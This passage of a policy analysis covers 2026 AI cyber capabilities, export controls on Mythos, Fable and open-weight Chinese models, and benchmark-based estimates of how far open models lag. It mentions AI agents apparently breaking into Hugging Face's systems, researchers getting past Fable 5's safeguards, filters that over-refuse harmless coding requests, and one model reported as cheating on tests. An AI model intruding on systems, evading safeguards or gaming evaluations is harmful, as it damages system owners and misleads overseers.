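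Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter in June against the US government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter said such models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and weaponising flaws. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos said that Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and that its real strength was writing working exploits. This concession weakens the letter's claim about weaponising flaws.

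The critics are largely right that public models could already find flaws in April 2026. Their case is much weaker for exploits, which matter more to an attacker who works from published patches and so already knows roughly where the flaw is. Fort himself argues that defenders need full exploits far less often than they need to find, sort and fix flaws. If so, a developer could restrict exploit-writing without hindering most defenders much, which is roughly what Anthropic later tried to do with Fable 5. It would still hinder defenders somewhat, because they also use exploits to prove that a flaw is real.

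### Defenders outside the programme

Other critics focus more on who couldn't use Mythos than on how good it was. The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that tiered access keeps capable models from defenders who weren't selected, while failing to keep them from attackers. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that a single company decided which infrastructure to defend first. It argues that Anthropic has limited staff and expertise and will miss things, including in hospital software, where the patients harmed would have had no say in the decision.

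Critics' best example is a July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI agent broke into part of the company's systems and moved between several of them over a weekend. To learn what the intruder had done, the security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The team first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

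Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) noted that the switch to a Chinese model attracted more attention than the intrusion. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models that refused as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face named none. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its own models, which it was testing with reduced refusals, were responsible for the intrusion. It then added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

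Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in The Batch's *When guardrails go wrong* that the case clearly showed how open models make defence easier. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but recommended that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

The safeguards that got in the way were on commercial models, and vetted access is meant to relax them for known defenders. Hugging Face received that access only after the breach. An organisation that first learns it needs approval during a weekend incident will struggle to get it in time, whatever the approval rules. But using an open-weight model instead suited Hugging Face unusually well, because it had the hardware and staff to run one with roughly 750 billion parameters. A water company with one technician has neither,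 and would probably benefit more from a security contractor with an approved account.

### The offensive overhang

A broader worry is an *offensive overhang*, a stock of attacks that have become possible before most defenders are ready for them. Suppose Brightgate has Mythos Preview and fixes its gateway, while fifty smaller makers of similar equipment don't have the model and leave their flaws in place. Nothing happens for some months, because most attackers don't have a comparable model. Then somebody publishes one. Criminals can now search all fifty products for flaws at once, and the makers, with no practice using such a tool, have to find and fix everything in a hurry. On this view, an earlier general release would have caused more trouble in April but left fewer unfixed flaws for attackers to exploit later.

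*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) explains why the backlog might matter more than it used to. Tailored attacks once took so much skilled labour that criminals kept them for valuable targets, and a small utility wasn't worth the effort. An AI agent can try thousands of targets, so attacks can be profitable even if they rarely succeed. Refusals and filters don't stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model, so Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build up offensive skills before attackers do.

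Restriction can also shrink the overhang, since each flaw a Glasswing partner fixes leaves one fewer for later attackers. The net effect depends on whether the partners' fixes outweigh those that excluded defenders would have made in the same months, less the damage attackers would have done with the model. Nobody has measured this. The overhang argument was strongest between April and June, when only Glasswing partners had access, and weakened once the public got a filtered version through Fable 5.

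*Asymmetry by Design*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes differential access, which would meet part of this worry if developers chose the right defenders. The Stimson Center, another think tank, doubts that better selection would be enough. Its *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* criticizes Washington and the industry for putting resources into restricting access while underfunding the work of making infrastructure harder to attack. This would be a reason to spend more on water companies under any release policy. It counts against restriction only if restriction takes money or attention that those companies would otherwise get.

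### An open-weight Mythos in April

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the blog Interconnects, went further than most critics on 6 October, arguing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He had been more cautious that April, conceding in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that an open-weight model at Mythos's level was a more difficult case than earlier scares about open models, because the danger to computer systems was real and present.

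He reasoned from GLM-5.3, which he judged had reached the level of skill that made Mythos alarming. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He thought a leak of Mythos would have caused a clear increase in security incidents, with more of the familiar kinds of attack arriving sooner, but not a jump to a new level of danger.

Lambert also made the argument testable. Critics who feared open-weight models had in effect predicted that the current ones would cripple digital infrastructure and do substantial harm of a kind not seen before AI. Lambert predicted that these critics would be wrong.

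Within weeks, a wave of serious flaw disclosures and reported hacks led Lambert (2026) to reconsider his argument. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stands by it but admits to being nervous about it. He writes that he isn't a security expert and that little separates technology companies having to work extra hard from public infrastructure going down. He now doubts that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he thinks he should have given more credit to those AI safety writers who had described the risk reasonably.

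Part of Lambert's complaint was about exaggeration, and some of his examples are stronger than others. The podcaster Rob Wiblin did say that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster". Anthropic had written only that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe", which is consistent with most of what Lambert expects.

A larger problem with the comparison between April and autumn is that the first Glasswing partners had had nearly five months to patch by the time Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August. If September was quiet, that may be because the head start worked, in which case the same model would have done more harm in April. Lambert's evidence can't separate this explanation from his own. A month is also a short time to judge by, since attackers may need longer to plan a serious operation.

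Lambert's underlying view is that open models are "providing balance" between attack and defence. Hugging Face's team, for example, could investigate the intrusion without anyone's permission. But attackers have the same freedom, and whether this balances out depends on which side can act faster. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get the right person to visit it.

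### Commercial interests

Almost everyone quoted here has a commercial interest in the debate. AISLE and Vidoc conclude that the valuable part is the system around the model, and both companies build such systems. Vidoc's article ends by recommending its own. Semgrep ran a test in which its own product came first. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that smaller models inside expert-built systems could match Mythos's results more cheaply. Stamos works for an AI security startup. Lambert sells research on the open-model economy to subscribers through his blog, Interconnects.

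The developers of closed models have more money at stake. Describing a model as too dangerous to release is good advertising, and restricting access can hide a shortage of computing capacity. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a *Financial Times* report, based on several unnamed people, that Anthropic was holding Mythos back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. Safety could also have been a reason. Open-weight rivals also threaten the prices these companies can charge. Lawfare repeats a claim, which Axios attributed to a source close to the Trump administration, that leading AI labs or their allies lobby every three to five months for a ban on open-weight models.

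AISLE published its models' full answers, so outsiders could examine its method in detail. Anthropic could not be as open about Mythos Preview in April because maintainers had not yet fixed most of the flaws the model had found. Vidoc noted that over 99% of those flaws were still secret, so anyone judging the model from its public examples saw less than 1% of its findings.

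## The case for extending controls to open-weight and foreign models

A gang that loses its account with one AI company can download another company's model the same afternoon. This could be a reason to restrict the second model too, though critics of controlled release see it as a reason to stop restricting the first. Zvi Mowshowitz, who comments on AI policy, argued in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let people publish any open-weight model under any circumstances and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks.

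On this view, the date of the earliest unrestricted release is what matters. Suppose three developers build models as skilled as Mythos Preview, one in April, one in June and one in August. If the first two vet their users and the third publishes its weights on 1 August, attackers have the capability on 1 August, however strict the other two are. Persuading the third to wait until 1 November would give defenders another 92 days, which is how long the water company took to install Brightgate's patch. The case therefore requires only a delay, not a permanent stop to open-weight releases, which Toner thinks would fail. However, someone would have to be able to impose that delay on foreign developers, such as one in Beijing.

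### The US directive of June 2026

The US government took its most forceful step against an American company. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

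Export controls usually apply to something that changes hands, such as a chip or a file, but Anthropic's customers received only answers. The law firm Mayer Brown called this use of export law novel in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Commerce Department had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) was more concerned about what would follow, because a series of one-off orders can come to work like a general rule that never went out for public comment.

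The government eased the order in two steps. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". *Alert* (Sivesind, 2026) put their number at roughly 100, all American. OpenAI said the same day that, at the government's request, it would offer its new GPT-5.6 first to a few government-approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

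On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether. According to his letter, quoted in Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*, Anthropic had agreed to find and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining about tighter limits on coding and on basic biology questions. The order had lasted 18 days, but the government stayed involved, and since October it has helped Anthropic vet the members of its top access tier.

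None of this affected foreign developers. When Anthropic checked whether other models could reproduce the Amazon researchers' results with Fable 5, several weaker ones could, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 to its subscribers, and three days later it made the model available for anyone to download. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2's hacking skill similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, so it was no replacement for Mythos 5. But CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits. For about two weeks, nobody could use Fable 5, which had demonstrated one exploit in the Amazon report, while anyone with enough hardware could run GLM-5.2.

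Sivesind reports that Saif Khan, who helped design earlier US export controls, and the security researcher Niels Provos both objected that Washington was restricting American models without a credible plan for comparable foreign ones. The objection is fair as it applies to defenders, since even the infrastructure operators among Anthropic's partners lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks. It is less clear that attackers gained anything, because they would have had GLM-5.2 in June with or without the order, and they lost access to Fable 5 too.

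### Chips and distillation

The US government cannot order a Chinese company to withhold its model weights, but it has tried to make future Chinese models harder to train, mostly by restricting chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports country by country and controlled exports of some closed models' weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, two days before it was due to take effect, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), though it also restricted sales of certain high-end chips to China.

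China seems to be short of computing power. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10<sup>26</sup>, five times that amount.

Better hacking skill may not require a much larger training run, though. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and its model page, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to later training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company made K3.1 Pro similarly, by giving Kimi K3 much more of this later training. Later training also uses chips, but it let both companies improve their models sharply without building new ones from scratch. Banned chips may also be getting past the controls. In July the White House accused Moonshot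 of using banned Nvidia chips, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro three months later.

A developer can also save effort through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic urged the government to treat distillation by Chinese companies as a national security threat, and that officials then threatened sanctions. In October, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) still described US sanctions on the Chinese industry as a possibility.

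Brockman thinks the public is right to care about distillation but that the solution is ultimately technical. OpenAI uses software and human reviewers to look for customers who score the model's answers, try to extract its reasoning, or generate large amounts of synthetic data. A closed developer can do this by itself, without any power over the company doing the copying.

Blocking distillation would widen the capability gap most if Chinese models got their hacking skill from American ones. GLM-5.3 gained at least some of its skill by practising cyber tasks in simulated environments, where Z.ai rewarded it for finding flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer can train a model this way without querying Claude. Distillation could still have improved the general coding ability that this skill depends on, but outsiders can't easily tell how much.

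Concern about distillation may have contributed to the June directive. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and could distill it. Anthropic says the government never raised the issue.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights so that it could test the model and strengthen its safeguards. As far as is publicly known, no government ordered the delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, and that open-source maintainers could ask for a GLM model to scan their code.

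Z.ai also opened a public ledger of flaws that its models had found. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* gives the total at launch as 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping the rest secret while it notified the projects. The maintainers therefore had about two weeks' warning before anyone could download a model that might find the same flaws, far less time than the water company needed just to install a finished patch.

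The delay also did not cover Z.ai's own service, where customers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, with coding subscriptions starting at $18 a month. Z.ai could ban those customers, but an attacker willing to risk losing an account did not have to wait until the end of August.

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August under a new licence, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3*. GLM-5.2 had come with the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Under the new licence, companies that rent the model out must pass a Z.ai security review if their revenue is above a certain level, as IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) explains. Noze.it's *GLM-5.3* reports 94,403 downloads by 2 September. A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, had 441,348 downloads and came with the MIT licence.

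### Moonshot's removal of cyber data

Moonshot tried to make the published Kimi K3.1 Pro model itself less dangerous. The Indian Express reports that the company removed cyber-related material from both the training text and the simulated training environments, while trying to preserve general coding skill. Moonshot said it aimed "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

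To measure the effect, it compared the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts. Both had to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin gives Moonshot's scores for two other models on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

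The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. One likely reason is that general coding skill carries over to hacking. Another is that Moonshot was building on K3, so the new model probably kept whatever hacking skill K3 had.

Moonshot's comparison doesn't test whether someone who downloads K3.1 Pro could train the missing skill back in. Filtering ought to be harder to undo than a trained refusal, because a model that refuses still has the skill, whereas a filtered model never learned some of it. But Z.ai more than doubled its model's score on an exploit-writing test through later training alone, which suggests that the skill can be added afterward. Someone with suitable exercises and enough computing power could probably recover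 much of the lost 9.5 points. K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion-parameter class, so retraining it would be expensive, and a government or a large company is more likely to manage it than a criminal gang.

An attacker could more easily use DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, which beat the filtered K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own test. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, now has the problem that Anthropic faced in April, because it gave up some capability that a competitor's model supplies. Filtering can still help, because the best downloadable model would be somewhat weaker if DeepSeek and Z.ai did the same.

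### China's draft export controls

China's government has the most power over these developers. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to The Indian Express. A ministry spokesperson, quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, warned that AI able to write and modify malicious code could be used against critical infrastructure, and that "non-state actors" might get hold of it.

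General-purpose models come under a separate heading. ChinaTalk explains that a company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a model that passes any one of three thresholds:

- at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training
- at least 2 trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or usage

The Straits Times also reports that the controls would apply to models trained on "important data", which Chinese regulators define broadly. GLM-5.3, with about 750 billion parameters, is well below the size threshold. A successor of the same size would need a licence only if officials counted it among the top ten, perhaps for its hacking capability.

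The exemptions matter more than the thresholds for open-weight models. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. The ministry also promised automatic licences for open-source development, which would let companies proceed once they had registered. ChinaTalk points out that developers now have an incentive to publish large models before the rules become final. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which is over the size threshold, a week after the draft appeared and promised to release the weights by 4 November.

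Part of the system is already in force. Since 16 October, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue required this. It isn't clear whether publishing weights counts as an export, though the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to it. The ministry took comments until 15 November and was then to announce a final version, according to The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026). Leonhard Xu, a consultant quoted there, cautioned that an export control is usually not a ban.

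China could therefore delay an open-weight release, but little in the draft suggests that China wants to. ChinaTalk reads the rules on frontier models as mainly protecting Chinese companies' intellectual property. The rules might stop a foreign firm from buying a Chinese developer but still let that developer release its model's weights.

### Proposals to restrict open weights in the United States

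In July the White House favoured banning particular Chinese open-weight models over a blanket ban, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying privately for limits on Chinese open models. OpenAI had also signed an open letter against regulating open weights. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI objects only to Chinese models, but that objection is harder to defend on safety grounds, since criminals can misuse American open-weight models just as easily.

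OpenAI's leaders were more restrained in public. On 17 August Brockman warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. In October the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, urged businesses to prefer Western models for cybersecurity work. In Global Times' *OpenAI CFO’s claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), a Chinese expert replied that how a company deploys a model and controls access to it matters more than where the developer is based, and that Friar's remarks reflected commercial pressure. Friar's advice concerns the safety of the businesses using the models, and following it would not stop attackers from using GLM.

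The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill before Congress from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would require safety frameworks and incident reports and create an emergency power to shut models down. Its full licensing scheme applies only to developers with very large revenue and AI spending. According to thezvi, opponents fear that a regulator could lower those thresholds and thereby eliminate open models, but he thinks such a bill places no restrictions on open models in practice. The shutdown power would work on Fable 5, as the June directive did, but not on weights that people have already copied.

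By October none of this had pushed Chinese models out of the American market. The Straits Times reported that Z.ai was offering its models through Amazon's cloud service.

### Recall, jurisdiction and the cost to defenders

Nobody can recall published weights, so most controls on them have to take effect before publication. Supporters of control can argue that a government could still require the companies that rent models out to check their customers and watch for misuse. That would go further than the review in Z.ai's licence. Many users will depend on these companies, since KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* puts the minimum for running that model at 217 GB, but an attacker who can afford the hardware would not need them.

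Jurisdiction is a harder problem because an American ban would restrict people who obey American law but not a ransomware gang abroad. Depending on its terms, a ban in force in July might have stopped Hugging Face's security team from using GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in. Supporters of a ban could reply that Chinese developers want American customers and might hold their weights back for longer to keep them. The ban would then be useful mainly as a threat, and the US government would have to say what a developer could do to avoid it.

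Even when restrictions work, they also hinder defenders and researchers. In *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, a security researcher told Axios that he uses the most advanced models to see how skills such as persuasion and flaw-finding are developing. He worried that he would be less able to anticipate attacks if he lost access to the best American systems while Chinese ones improved. Vetted access could solve this problem for an established researcher, though it does less for a student or a volunteer who maintains software alone.

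Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes rewarding American labs for publishing open-weight models, which is nearly the opposite of a ban. The labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation and other threats. Under the proposal, they would get it if they agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests. Defenders could then run a strong model on their own machines without depending on a Chinese supplier. The institute concedes that the range of models good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish is narrow. One reasonable limit on hacking skill would be the level of models people can already download, since an American model no better at exploits than GLM-5.3 would give attackers little that they lack, though it would not slow down the next Chinese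 release.

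## How many months pass before others match a restricted model

In 2026, most measurements put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, though the gap ranges from zero to more than eight months depending on which skill the tests measure. Rival closed developers catch up much faster, and OpenAI had a model close to Mythos Preview within weeks. Withholding a model gives defenders at most the time it takes others to match it.

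### Turning test scores into months

Testers usually give an open-weight model and several older closed models the same tasks. They then find the closed model with the most similar score and count the months between the two releases. If an open model released in June and a closed model released in February both solve 40% of the tasks, the gap is four months.

AISI's *narrow tasks* each test one skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI used 70 of them for its comparison. It rated 18 as suitable for technical people with little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. A model gets five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

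"The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack, tests whether a model can carry out a long plan. AISI runs each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, and averages the number of steps completed. The steps must be completed in order, so a model that gets stuck on step 12 never reaches step 13, even if it could have completed that step easily.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well models write exploits for 41 since-fixed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch, much like an attacker working from a published fix. The model must then build the most powerful exploit it can. Software checks for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running any code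 the attacker likes. Some testers report the share of these abilities that a model achieved, while others count only the exploits that reached the top level, so two ExploitBench percentages may measure different things.

CyberGym tests an easier stage, in which the model has to trigger a known flaw, usually by making the program crash, but doesn't have to discover the flaw or take control of anything. A crash alone is weak evidence of a useful discovery. Noze.it's *GLM-5.3* notes that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, people checked the 759 resulting crashes and confirmed only 9 zero-days.

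### Measurements of open-weight models

AISI published its first public comparison in July. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI's headline estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from these two results. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

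AISI considers the result from the range weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stopped. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse, finishing behind Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier that wasn't the best of its time. The 4-to-7-month estimate therefore describes the best open model, and others can be further behind.

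CAISI, the US testing centre, reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2 by another method. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines several benchmarks into one scale and treats success on harder tasks as evidence of greater skill. A 400-point lead on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points higher would solve it about 91% of the time. GLM-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.6, which puts it a little over four months behind.

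The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 completed an average of 17 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten runs. On ExploitBench, it gained 32% of the possible abilities, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but it never ran code of its choice. The best American models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws.

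The joint assessment doesn't give the lag in months, but an older result allows a rough estimate. Digital Today reported that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones in AISI's spring tests. If AISI ran both models under the same conditions, K3 did slightly better than Opus 4.6, which was released between five and six months earlier. In its own test, Moonshot compared its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only with other open models, so the results don't show how far K3.1 Pro is behind closed ones.

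GLM-5.3 has had the most testing. CAISI assessed it on 17 September, using four benchmarks, and called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking that it had examined. CAISI estimated that it was about four months behind the best American models, according to IlSoftware.it's *Anthropic*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found a longer lag. On Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, GLM-5.3 matched the scores the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, for which Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

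Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's had now reached malicious actors. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a private Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. The test had 100 tasks, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, so GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were only two successes apart.

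Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a much larger gap in October. Its CyScenarioBench tests models on attacks whose stages depend on one another. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed 12 of 12 in another. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that closed models began the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. By that comparison, GLM-5.3 was more than eight months behind at multi-stage attacks.

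A test published on 23 November suggests the opposite. The Israeli company A Security built web applications with planted flaws and ordinary defences, and gave seven models the same leads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run, and was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs. None of the five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did better. But A Security did not test any Anthropic model, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models, normally refuses most advanced hacking requests, so its score may understate its skill if it refused some here.

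The table lists the results in order of model release. Where the tester gave no figure in months, the table shows the number of months between release dates, or a dash if the test doesn't support a figure.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Test | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | The Last Ones | Behind Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
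| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Narrow tasks | Level with Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | The Last Ones | Level with Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Combined benchmarks | Level with Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and AISI | The Last Ones | 17 of 32 steps; best US models 28.5 | 5 to 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, via IlSoftware.it | Combined benchmarks | Best open-weight model tested | About 4 months |
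| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI (Barry) | Combined benchmarks | Best open-weight model on the index | 6 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic (Fasano and colleagues) | ExploitBench | 50 of 410 exploits; Mythos Preview 56 | 4.7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Irregular, via Pogorelec | Multi-stage scenarios | 3 of 13 completed | More than 8 months |
| GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | A Security, via Infosecurity Magazine | Planted web flaws | Matched or beat five closed models | – |

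### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

The 4.7 months in the table run from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to 28 August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. That is 143 days. Other start and end dates are just as defensible:

- Anthropic was already testing Mythos in March. Counting from when it had a working model adds at least a week, for a total of about five months or more.
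- Z.ai's own customers could use GLM-5.3 from 14 August. Counting to that date gives 129 days, or 4.2 months.
- Many of the infrastructure operators in Project Glasswing got access only after Anthropic expanded it on 2 June. They had at most 87 days before the weights came out, or 2.9 months.

The last figure is the most relevant to power and water companies. It is slightly less than the 92 days the imaginary water company took to install a single patch.

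All these counts assume that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, which the evidence only partly supports. Anthropic's ExploitBench result supports it, and so does CAISI's four-month estimate, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3's release. But Epoch AI's index implies a gap of 6 to 7 months, which goes back to January or February, before Mythos Preview was available outside Anthropic.

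Results on ExploitGym, a larger test of exploit-writing, also suggest that GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview. The test covers 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other software. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of them, or about 17%, within a two-hour limit. Opus 4.6 exploited 15, or less than 2%. GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% in CAISI's test, well above Opus 4.6 but only a little over half of Mythos Preview's rate. The comparison is rough because CAISI may have used a different time limit or selection of tasks.

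Z.ai's own figures are also mixed. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on CyberGym but was well behind it on ExploitBench. Most likely, GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at exploiting known browser flaws, but not in every skill. Matching all of Mythos Preview's skills therefore probably takes at least 4.7 months.

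Even so, the first close match came sooner than Anthropic's forecast might have suggested. Anthropic expected wide availability within 6 to 12 months, a range Cheng and colleagues had already given in May, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 about three months after that.

### Why the estimates differ

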